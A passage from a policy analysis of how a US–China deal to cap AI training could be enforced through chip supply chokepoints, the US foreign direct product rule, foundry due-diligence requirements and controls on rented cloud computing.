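
The last row is important for a government that can't sign a US–China treaty for domestic reasons. Belfield, like Trager and colleagues, mainly asks such a government to regulate AI properly at home. Under the MIRI draft, it generally has to join. The one clear exception is Taiwan, which Scher and colleagues hope would declare itself bound without joining, as it already does for nuclear safeguards. A two-party deal could extend this treatment to any country that complies without joining, as the Montreal Protocol does.

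### What the designs take for granted

All three designs rely on a concentrated chip supply, but concentration doesn't mean that the United States and China control it. Scher and colleagues note that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Belfield counts five places whose participation would be enough: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China is not among them. The MIRI plan assumes the first premise, control, because it assumes that the countries with the factories will join once they understand the danger. It also suggests that states with special leverage might get seats on the council.

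It deals with the second premise, reach, in much the same way. If every important supplier is a member, each can license its own exports, and nobody needs to apply American or Chinese law abroad. This works only while all of those suppliers remain members.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose depends on both the US and China wanting it. They acknowledge that this political will does not exist, and write that as of mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to halt AI development. They believe the will would appear if leaders understood the risk. That may be true, but leaders who understand a danger can still disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing it. Belfield's proposal avoids this problem by leaving China out, but it offers no remedy if China sells chips to countries that the participants refuse to supply.

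Scher and colleagues argue that a country trying to escape the controls would find it hard to copy the chip supply chain *clandestinely*. But a country outside the agreement could build a chip factory openly without breaking any promise. The coalition could refuse to sell it the machines, but after that would again have to rely on sanctions and force. In 2024, Belfield thought that smuggling was relatively small and that independent production was years or decades away. Both judgements need checking against what has happened since.

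Belfield's paper openly assumes that developing advanced AI requires large amounts of computing. He says his proposals would be much less compelling if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to train across scattered sites. Scher and colleagues propose banning such research to keep the assumption true, because the computing needed for a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. But their ban would apply only to members. Researchers in other countries could keep looking for methods that need less computing, and refusing them chips would give them another reason to do so.

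The three designs give the least attention to whether the controls would last. The MIRI draft limits chip production and research by members, which stops them from developing a way around the controls. But none of the designs explains how the controls would survive if several rich countries outside the agreement spent a decade and a great deal of money building their own chip supply.

### What the current talks could support

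A sceptic would say that these proposals are far beyond what Washington and Beijing can manage, and that for now their talks can support only exchanges between experts. The record so far supports this view, since the two governments have agreed to little more than further talks. On the same view, asking for joint export controls now might end even the exchanges they have.

Scher and colleagues sketch a six-stage path as an illustration, not a recommendation. In the first stage, the US and Chinese leaders issue a declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips. The second adds secure communication channels, confidential reports on powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. Negotiations on limits begin in the third stage, and the agreement, including its restrictions on non-parties, takes effect only in the fourth. The current talks have produced parts of the first stage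 and an unfinished version of the communication channel from the second.

The later stages would also require the United States to reverse its policy. Under the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval, so the United States would normally let China buy the chips it now withholds. Chipmaking equipment is more sensitive because it lasts longer, and every transfer would need the consent of both council members. Taken literally, this would let Washington block a Dutch machine bound for Shanghai and Beijing block one bound for Arizona. Better access to chips might be China's strongest reason to help enforce a deal, but it is also the part that an American president would find hardest to defend at home.

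The nuclear suppliers agreed on guidelines within 18 months of India's test, but they already had a treaty and an inspectorate to build on. AI has neither, so work on chip registers and inspection methods would be useful even if neither government is ready to promise a limit. Experts from the two countries could do some of that work through the kind of exchange that the sceptic thinks possible.

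## Who controls chips, chip factories and cloud capacity

The argument's first premise is true only if the United States and China can stop the few companies that make AI chips from supplying a particular country. Many of those companies are outside both the United States and China.

For this purpose, a stage of the supply chain is a chokepoint if it meets three conditions:

- Few companies supply it.
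- A buyer they turn away can't find or build a substitute within the time that matters. If a deal aims to buy five years, a substitute that takes ten comes too late.
- The supplier can tell who the buyer is. Otherwise it can't refuse one country and serve the rest.

Even when few factories can make a chip, export controls depend on identifying the real buyer. In 2024, researchers opened an AI processor from Huawei, a Chinese company under a strict US export ban since 2020, and found a component made by TSMC, almost the only place Huawei could have bought such parts. The House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said TSMC had produced nearly three million of these components for Sophgo, a Chinese design firm that ordered them as if for its own products.

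A large market share also doesn't amount to control, because a government needs nearly all the suppliers on its side to shut out a small buyer. Nvidia has over 80% of the accelerator market, according to an estimate in a chart from the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026). If a government had suppliers with 80% of the market on its side, and the market sold ten million chips a year, the remaining suppliers would still sell two million. A country that wants 20,000 chips would need only 1% of those.

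A government also can't necessarily control every company with an office in its country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish the country where a company has its headquarters from the country where it produces. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine positions in their map of the AI supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam's companies hold one position, while its territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov note that neither headquarters nor production alone establishes government control. A government also needs a law that lets it forbid a sale and a way to detect whether the company sells anyway.

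### The supply chain layer by layer

The table below lists, for each layer, the governments that have authority over the main suppliers because the companies are based or produce there. It leaves out the authority the US also claims over foreign factories that use American technology.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Who can order them to stop | Is it a chokepoint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML; Nikon for older types | The Netherlands; Japan | Yes, for a country that wants its own advanced factory |
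| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan | Yes, for the same country |
| Advanced fabrication and packaging | TSMC; Samsung | Taiwan; South Korea | Yes, though front companies can hide the buyer |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Yes, for companies that make accelerators |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; Huawei | United States; China | Yes, if both governments refuse |
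| Data centres | Many operators in many countries | The host country | No |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle; Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent; many smaller firms | The provider's home government and the host country | Only for very large customers |

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced, which only ASML makes, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2019 the Trump administration worked with the Dutch government to keep EUV machines out of China, and the House Select Committee reports that China still can't make 5-nanometre chips at scale. Seven years without a substitute is good evidence that EUV machines are a chokepoint. The United States restricted sales of older deep ultraviolet machines only to some Chinese factories, and China's share of ASML's sales of these machines rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. This contrast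 suggests that partial controls mostly redirect the trade, though the committee, which wants tighter controls, has a reason to stress it.

Refusing to sell a country chipmaking tools takes years to have an effect. It can stop a factory from opening, but it does nothing about chips that have already been made, and it would put little pressure on a country with no plans to make chips.

An accelerator combines logic chips, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which store data and move it quickly. Advanced packaging joins them. *AI Chip Components*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tracks all three components, and in its count TSMC makes all the logic wafers and does all the packaging. The three large memory makers have warned that demand in 2026 exceeds what they can supply, and the House Select Committee says that China has virtually no HBM production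 of its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the computing power of Huawei's chips in 2026 at less than 4% of Nvidia's, and estimates that the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

Accelerator design is the layer most concentrated in the United States. Chip historian Chris Miller said in Marketplace's *Semiconductor imports and exports have been rising all year* (2026) that almost all of the world's leading chip designers are there. American factories make only about 10% of the world's chips. Nvidia has a serious competitor in Google, which designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, with another American company, Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that they had the computing power of two million H100s. A country that Washington has cut off from Nvidia gains nothing from this competition,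 because Google and Broadcom have to obey the same government.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A cloud company can cut a customer off the same day, which no toolmaker can do. But the remaining 29% gives a small customer plenty of other computing to rent, and a customer can also rent through an intermediary. Data centres are even easier to replace, since any country with land, electricity and money can build one, but the chips inside them are hard to replace.

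### Where the computing is and who runs it

Using customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world. The American share rose from 60% to 63% a year in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, from an investment newsletter that reproduces Epoch's data. China received 18% of the chips by number, but most were weaker.

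MUFG's chart gives the United States 75%, China 15% and the European Union under 5%. These are estimates for 2025–26, so they aren't directly comparable with a total since 2022. The figures for China are the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their own figures for China as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

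Who controls a chip depends on more than where it is. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, researchers in Britain and Finland, ask how much computing is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies sold the chips. They cover nine public cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

A data center's nationality can depend on whether one looks at its location, its owner or its chip vendor. Under a preliminary 2025 agreement, the United Arab Emirates might import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, according to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025). About 100,000 would go to systems run by G42, an Emirati company, and 400,000 to American companies building there. All of this computing would be on Emirati territory, but American companies would own four-fifths of it, and an American company would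 supply all the chips. Location, ownership and chip supply each give a government a different power. The Emirati government could send police into the building, while the US government could order an American owner to drop a customer and could refuse to license the next delivery of chips.

The three questions leave out who uses the computing. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that Chinese companies get about a fifth of their computing by renting it abroad, mostly in the Malaysian state of Johor. So Chinese companies use some of the 18% in the rest of the world.

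### Allied suppliers would be third countries too

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would not be parties to a US–China deal, so the deal could not oblige them to enforce it. The need for their cooperation depends on what the deal is meant to prevent.

Producing an advanced accelerator depends on every layer of the supply chain, from lithography to design, so a refusal at any one layer is enough to stop it. The US government can block a sale of finished Nvidia chips without help from Taiwan or South Korea by refusing a licence, or by starting to require one if it doesn't already. For blocking such sales, the first premise is close to true, because the only other country with a substantial line of accelerators is China, the other party to the deal.

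The premise is much weaker for chips that someone else designs. FuriosaAI, a South Korean start-up, sells an accelerator made by TSMC with memory from SK Hynix. The chip is for running models, not training them, but the same suppliers could make a training chip. Neither Washington nor Beijing has ordinary authority over any of these three companies. American toolmakers and design-software companies supply the industry, which gives Washington some influence, but using it against a particular chip means applying American law to factories abroad. The premise is weakest for a country that wants to build its own factory, because the Dutch and Japanese governments license the lithography machines it would need to buy.

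The two powers could seek these governments' consent. The 2019 agreement on EUV machines shows that an ally will sometimes give up a valuable market at Washington's request, but that market was China, and the Dutch government had its own security concerns about China. Asking the Dutch to refuse sales to Brazil or India, to enforce a limit they did not help write, would be a bigger request.

The allies would have another reason to hesitate. South Korea and Japan both fund national AI models, so the limit would restrict them as well as the countries they were supposed to refuse to supply. They could reasonably demand a say in it or an exemption, much as France won looser terms from the other nuclear suppliers. Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and would not sign anything with the Taiwanese government, so Washington would have to arrange Taiwan's part separately. Taiwan would also be limiting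 its most important export partly for the benefit of China, which threatens it.

If other countries did not consent, the United States could pressure them. The MATCH Act, a bill the House Select Committee recommends, would require the government to first ask allies to match American restrictions on chipmaking tools and then close any remaining gaps on its own. The bill is aimed at China, so a joint US–China deal would have to apply the same method to other countries. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) warned that even close partners were already growing skeptical of Washington's use of economic tools for security, and that some were calling for AI computing from outside the United States.

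### What China would add

China's accelerators are a small part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. China can't meet its own needs. Chips designed in the United States will provide about 65% of the computing available to China in 2027, according to an Institute for Progress study summarised by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

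China would therefore contribute mainly by refusing to sell to countries that the US turns away, since a small share of Huawei's output could meet a small country's needs. Better Chinese chips would make Huawei a more attractive alternative and China's refusal to sell more valuable to the deal.

Beijing also has some authority over computing abroad, because Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent run cloud services outside China. Chinese law already requires the country's companies to hand over data stored abroad when the government demands it, and ordering them to drop a customer would be a modest extension of that power. But Chinese companies abroad often use American chips. The House Select Committee cites a report that Alibaba was training its latest models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Washington and Beijing both have some control over such data centres, and either could disrupt the customer's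 service.

China's other strength is minerals. It refines around nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and, as Miller notes in *The chip war's next battleground*, chipmaking tools. Few other countries refine them, and a new refinery takes years to build. But the buyers are companies that make magnets, components and machines. A country that wants accelerators usually doesn't buy rare earths itself, so Beijing couldn't use them against it directly. Minerals would be more useful for pressuring the Netherlands or Japan, if Beijing were willing to use them for the deal.

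### A country that wants 20,000 accelerators

The government of a hypothetical mid-sized country with cheap electricity and no chip industry wants 20,000 H100-class accelerators for a national data centre, an order worth about $600 million. (Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced a first order of similar size in 2025, for 18,000 newer Nvidia chips.) The country has not agreed to the cap on training, and 20,000 chips are enough to exceed it.

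Control of AI chips starts with Nvidia, and whether the US government also has a say currently depends on the destination country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. It also restores a licence requirement for countries on three US restricted lists, which include China, Russia and the Gulf monarchies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Chile is on none of these lists, so a Chilean buyer with no Chinese owner or customers would generally not need a licence.

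An earlier framework would have covered far more of the world, but the US government never enforced it, and the same rule formally removed it, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Washington would need a similar framework to enforce a deal worldwide. It could act faster for a single country, since the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting other officials. The US might then block applications without formally refusing them. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia, and that the bureau returned all the applications without acting on them.

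If Nvidia can't sell, the country might try AMD or Google, but Washington can stop them in the same way.

Companies further up the supply chain could not easily cut off this country alone, because TSMC and SK Hynix make parts for Nvidia in bulk, before anyone knows where each chip will go. Taiwan's government could stop finished servers at its ports if a company had assembled them in Taiwan. South Korea's government could refuse this buyer only by cutting off Nvidia's memory supply, which would hurt all of Nvidia's other customers. The Dutch government has no control over the sale, because ASML delivered the machines to TSMC long ago.

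The country then asks Huawei, whose leading chip in 2025 was roughly comparable to an H100. American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to the House Select Committee. The order would take a tenth of that. Chinese companies want those chips too, so Huawei might charge a high price or make the buyer wait. But it could fill the order if Beijing allowed it. In that case, the country would still get its chips despite Washington's refusal, with some delay and extra expense.

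If Beijing also refused, the country could try to rent chips from a cloud company. Washington and Beijing could order their own cloud companies to turn it away. An independent operator in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates might still accept, if its government allowed the deal and the operator was willing to risk its future supply of American chips. Renting 500 chips from each of 40 companies would attract less attention than renting 20,000 from one, but the chips would be poorly suited to a large training run because they would not share one fast network.

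The slowest way for a country to get AI chips would be to commission a new accelerator from a design firm outside the United States and China. That would take perhaps two or three years and a lot of money, and the country would still need TSMC or Samsung to make the chip and one of the three memory companies to supply the memory. Taiwan's and South Korea's governments would then be the ones best placed to refuse.

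## The foreign direct product rule and factories outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), the US government can require a licence before anyone ships a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a customer in Chile, because TSMC uses American machines to make it. This applies even if the chip never enters the United States and contains nothing made there. The argument's second premise, reach, depends mainly on this rule.

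### How the rule works

American export law applies to goods inside the United States and to American-made goods anywhere. It also applies to the "direct product" of American technology or software, which means whatever someone makes immediately by using it. This can include a foreign product with no American content at all, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* points out. (Mondaq is a website that republishes law firms' briefings.)

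BIS has written several versions of the rule for different goods and customers. Each has a product scope, which describes the item and how its maker produced it. A chip can fall within the scope if its maker used listed American technology or software, such as a chip-design program. It can also be in scope if it was made in a plant where a "major component", meaning equipment essential to production, is based on American technology. TSMC's factories use machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so a chip made there would be in scope even if its designers had avoided American software.

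Each version also applies only to items going to certain countries (its destination scope) or certain companies (its end-user scope). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) says the rules target specific combinations of items, destinations, end users and end uses.

An item that meets both tests is "subject to" American export law. Anyone who ships it, whatever their nationality, must get a licence if the regulations require one for that shipment. This still applies after the first sale, so a later owner may need a licence to send the item to another country, or even to transfer it to a new user in the same country.

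Exports that need a licence can still be approved. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for advanced chips going to more than forty countries. Officials would presume approval for many of them, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, but presume denial for China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. The government can therefore make its policy much stricter or looser without changing the rule that gives it jurisdiction.

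People often confuse the FDPR with the *de minimis* rule, which is based on a product's American content. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is subject to American export law if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a few heavily sanctioned countries. Suppose a Korean company sells a server for $100,000 and $20,000 of that is controlled American parts. The share is 20%, so in most markets the server isn't subject to American export law under this rule. If the share were 30%, the company could get below 25% by replacing some of those parts with Korean ones.

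Whether the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies to a server depends on how the accelerator inside it was made. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an advanced chip subject to American law stays subject to it after a foreign company builds it into a foreign server.

### From one company to the whole world

The rule dates from 1959, but few people outside export law had heard of it before the United States used it against Huawei. In 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. TSMC could keep making Huawei's chips because they contained so little American content. In May 2020 the department extended the rule to chips that Huawei had designed and foreign plants had made with American equipment. In August it extended the rule again to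 cover other companies' chips if Huawei was a party to the sale. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei after May and stopped shipping to it in mid-September.

Seagate, a hard drive maker, read the rule differently and kept selling to Huawei after its competitors had stopped. In 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty for shipping Huawei more than seven million drives.

In October 2022 BIS went from applying the rule to single companies to applying it to a country. It wrote one version for advanced computing chips going to China and another for supercomputers there. A year later it tightened the limits after learning that some chips just outside them were nearly as good for training. It also extended the rule to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid it by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

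The versions of the rule added in December 2024 cover the machines that make chips. One applies to certain advanced tools going to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Another applies to almost every kind of chipmaking tool, but only if the customer is one of 16 companies that BIS marked with a "Footnote 5" on the Entity List.

Under these versions of the rule, a foreign tool also falls within the product scope merely by containing a chip from a plant with American equipment. BIS found American tools so common in chip factories that it told exporters to presume that any chip had passed through at least one. Since modern chipmaking machines all contain chips, these versions reach "virtually every piece" of such equipment in the world, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. The article calls even the basic rule a long reach for jurisdiction.

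BIS then exempted much of what the rule would otherwise cover. Tools shipped from 33 listed countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, are generally exempt unless the exporter's parent company is from China or another embargoed country. BIS reasoned that these governments belong to international export-control groups and have the authority to control the tools themselves. South Korea and Taiwan are not on the list. For the advanced tools, a country can also gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls, much as under the Montreal Protocol.

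The version for advanced chips, by contrast, became global under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing framework that the government never enforced. The November 2026 rule abolished most of that framework but kept the worldwide destination scope in section 734.9(h) of the regulations. Morrison Foerster call keeping that scope a major development. Any sufficiently advanced chip made with American technology is now subject to American export law wherever it is going, although BIS requires no licence for most destinations. To hold another country to the limits of a deal, the United States would only have to add a licence requirement, without claiming new jurisdiction over chips.

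### What a chip factory has to check

The rule depends on the factory knowing what it is making. The Sophgo affair showed how badly this can go wrong at TSMC, a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains that a contract may forbid the foundry to study the customer's design file, and that the file may not reveal the chip's performance anyway. A customer can also take unfinished chips to a separate packaging company, which combines them into a more powerful product.

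BIS had earlier told foundries to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But a chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and a dishonest customer could order one with just under 50 billion.

The 2025 rule therefore reversed the burden of proof. A foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre or newer technology is a controlled data-centre chip. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) lists ways to overcome the presumption. An "approved" or "authorized" designer can attest that the chip's performance is below the limit. Or the foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and confirm that its transistor count is below the limit (the basic limit is 30 billion; an H100 has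 80 billion). An approved packaging company can also confirm the count.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, most of them American, and 24 packaging companies. A designer not on the approved list could still be authorized if it was headquartered in Taiwan or certain allied countries, had no parent in an embargoed country, and agreed to give the foundry information about itself. The foundry sends this information to BIS every quarter, along with a questionnaire that covers, for example, whether the customer is overpaying or has named a freight company as the final destination.

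Authorized status was meant to be temporary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for applying for full approval from April to 31 December 2026, after which applicants keep the status for 180 days. By the middle of 2027, most designers of advanced accelerators could therefore need to be on a US government list to avoid applying for licences.

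The November 2026 rule made that list more important. If a designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the restricted country groups or the five newly listed countries, which include Malaysia, a transistor count from the foundry or packager is no longer enough to clear the chip. The designer generally has to be approved or authorized. BIS also created a licence requirement for data-centre chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized, whatever the chips' destination.

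Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that this affects designers in friendly countries, "notably including Israel". Under the 2025 criteria, Israel is not in the country groups whose companies can be authorized, so an Israeli designer needs full approval. The effect is rather arbitrary. Nvidia, Intel and Apple employ many chip designers in Israel, and their chips are cleared because the parent companies are on the approved list, while an Israeli start-up whose engineers used to work for one of them has to apply.

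Within days, TSMC began halting some orders for chips at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets an American licence, which will leave Chinese designers mostly with 28- and 40-nanometre technology, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also held shipments for designers outside China. Chips at these sizes go into phones, televisions and cars as well as data centres. TSMC had not confirmed the wider pause when The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) covered it, and nobody has published how many shipments are affected. In South Korea, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported fears that Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies would suffer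 too.

In less than a week, a new American regulation changed what a Taiwanese company would make for customers in several countries. This is encouraging evidence that a two-party deal could reach other countries, but it also suggests that the rule covers far more trade than it needs to.

### One accelerator and four countries

Suppose an Israeli start-up without BIS approval designs an accelerator. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and a Malaysian company packages it and ships it to a data centre in Chile. No American company is a party to any of these transactions.

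BIS first looks at the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more are controlled. The Israeli chip has a TPP of 8,000, compared with roughly 16,000 for an H100. It was also made in a plant full of American machines. The rule covers chips bound for any country, so the chip is subject to American law before it leaves Taiwan.

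TSMC needs a licence to send the chip to Malaysia, both because Malaysia is one of the five newly listed countries and because the designer is neither approved nor authorized. An exception lets foundries send chips abroad for further manufacturing, but a chip this powerful qualifies only if its designer has one of those two statuses. The packager then needs another licence to ship the chip to Chile because of the designer's status, even though Chile isn't on any of the lists. BIS can stop the sale by refusing either application.

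If BIS approves the designer, the manufacturing exception covers the shipment to Malaysia, and the shipment from there to Chile generally needs no licence. But the chip is still subject to American law. The data centre would need a licence to sell it later to a Chinese company's Chilean subsidiary, and if BIS added Chile to its list, the next shipment from Malaysia to Chile would need one too.

Next, suppose the designer cuts the chip's TPP to 1,000. That is below every threshold in the advanced-chip rule, so the rule no longer applies, and the approved designer can tell TSMC so. The Chilean buyer can then buy any number of these chips, but it would need at least eight to match one of the originals.

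Finally, if the powerful version were designed without American software and made in a factory without American equipment, it would no longer be a direct product of American technology, and the FDPR wouldn't cover it at any level of performance. (The *de minimis* rule might still cover the finished server, if it contained enough controlled American parts.) The factory's foreign machines couldn't be direct products of American technology either. ASML, for example, makes the light sources for its EUV machines in California.

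### Where the reach runs out

Only the last version of the example takes a powerful chip entirely outside the rule. BIS presumes that no factory like the one in that version was in normal commercial use in 2024, though China is trying hard to build one.

Even where the rule applies, American officials can't stop a delivery at a Taiwanese factory. They can fine a company that has assets in the United States, or put it on the Entity List and cut off its American supplies. TSMC could hardly survive being listed, since it needs American spare parts and software and sells most of its output to American customers. A small packaging company with second-hand machines and no American business has much less to lose. Nearly all the companies that can make advanced accelerators are in TSMC's position, which helps Washington enforce the rule.

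A government might also forbid its companies to comply. In June 1982 the Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. The British and French governments ordered companies to deliver anyway. A Dutch court ordered the Dutch subsidiary of an American firm to honour its contract. When the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries shipped compressors on the French government's orders, the Reagan administration cut it off from American exports. Reagan withdrew the restrictions that November.

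The pipeline case shows that the rule can fail when several important allies resist together, but those allies had the factories in their own countries. Chile could object to an American licence refusal, but it couldn't order TSMC to sell. Taiwan could, but it depends on the United States for its defence. Malaysia could order a packaging company to release chips already in the country, though the company might never receive another batch. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion may themselves face import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

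The rule's reach, like US control, is probably weakest for chipmaking tools. If India ordered lithography machines for a new factory, the December 2024 versions of the rule would not apply, because they cover only embargoed destinations and named companies. BIS could write a new version that covers India, but as long as the exemption for Dutch and Japanese exporters remained, the Dutch and Japanese governments would still decide whether to allow the sale.

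The MATCH Act, the bill on allied tool controls, would narrow this exemption for China. It is not yet law. If the outgoing Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### The objection from international law

Under international law, a state can normally make rules for what happens on its territory and for what its own citizens and companies do. Neither ground lets Washington regulate a sale to a Chilean customer by TSMC, a Taiwanese company working in Taiwan. The European Community made this objection during the pipeline dispute, arguing that goods and technology have no nationality, so a country cannot claim authority over foreigners merely because they hold something that came from it.

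The United States replies that the rule regulates American technology, which foreign companies are free to do without. BIS argued in its 2024 text that because American-made tools already need a licence for certain Chinese factories, tools that foreigners make directly with American technology should need one too. American officials also appeal to security, since international law lets a state act against some foreign conduct that threatens its vital interests. The usual punishment is refusing to trade with the offender, which any country may do within its own territory.

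The first reply works better for future sales than for past ones. A foundry that buys an etching machine today knows the conditions, but TSMC bought many of its machines before BIS wrote the rules that now govern what it may make with them, and it couldn't replace them if it disliked the new terms. Sales contracts often require buyers to follow American export law as it changes, which helps Washington's case but doesn't make the buyer's choice much freer. The appeal to security would be fairly persuasive if the deal limited an ability that could cause mass deaths anywhere, and much less so if it merely stopped a Chilean university from training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

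No international court has settled the question for chips, and companies have mostly complied anyway. A challenge in American courts may be a more immediate risk. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government regulate foreign persons' shipments of items under American jurisdiction, which gives a rule about chips a solid legal basis. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that the act authorizes the November rule's control on rented computing. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over rented computing, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

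China has been one of the loudest critics of this kind of jurisdiction, and in 2021 it issued rules that let its government forbid compliance with such foreign laws. But it has also copied the idea. In October 2025 Beijing announced that foreign companies would need Chinese licences for certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value (a *de minimis* test far stricter than the American one) or if the makers had used Chinese rare-earth technology (a direct product test). It suspended the measure for a year the following month, as part of a trade truce. A joint scheme would therefore ask Beijing to accept a principle that it has already used itself. A third country's objection would become more serious, because two foreign governments would be claiming a say over its purchases without its agreement.

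## Licence conditions and customer checks on rented computing

The foreign direct product rule lets Washington control the transfer of a chip from the factory to its first buyer and then to later owners. But a company that rents a chip never takes delivery of it, and only data crosses the border. Chinese companies have used rentals to work with accelerators that the United States would not let them buy.

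In 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to a data centre in Indonesia, where a local telecoms company had installed them for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up. The Financial Times reported a larger arrangement in Japan, where Tencent, one of China's biggest technology companies, had access to some 15,000 Blackwell B200s through a Japanese operator. A similar arrangement involving Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, has so far only been alleged.

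By the US government's measure of chip performance, 15,000 B200s equal about 34,000 H100s. That is slightly more than the 32,000 H100s that could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days if one fast network connected them all.

Most people in the trade thought it was legal to sell computing on these chips to China as a service. The October 2023 controls covered chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that BIS did not expressly say whether this included chips whose owner sold computing to China in this way. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the earlier rules "arguably" left remote access open.

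To close this gap in a two-party deal, the supplier states would have to regulate how a data centre uses its chips long after they arrive. The United States has tried this with single machines. Companies that applied for licences to export high-performance computers had to say who any remote users were, where they were, and how much of the machine they could use. Collecting this information is much harder for a data centre with hundreds of customers who come and go.

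### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country.

Buyers in 18 favoured places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have received chips without a licence. For most other countries, officials would have presumed approval of licence applications up to a national cap, and for the most sensitive ones, denial, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The usual cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Each recipient could also have bought up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700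 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards the cap.

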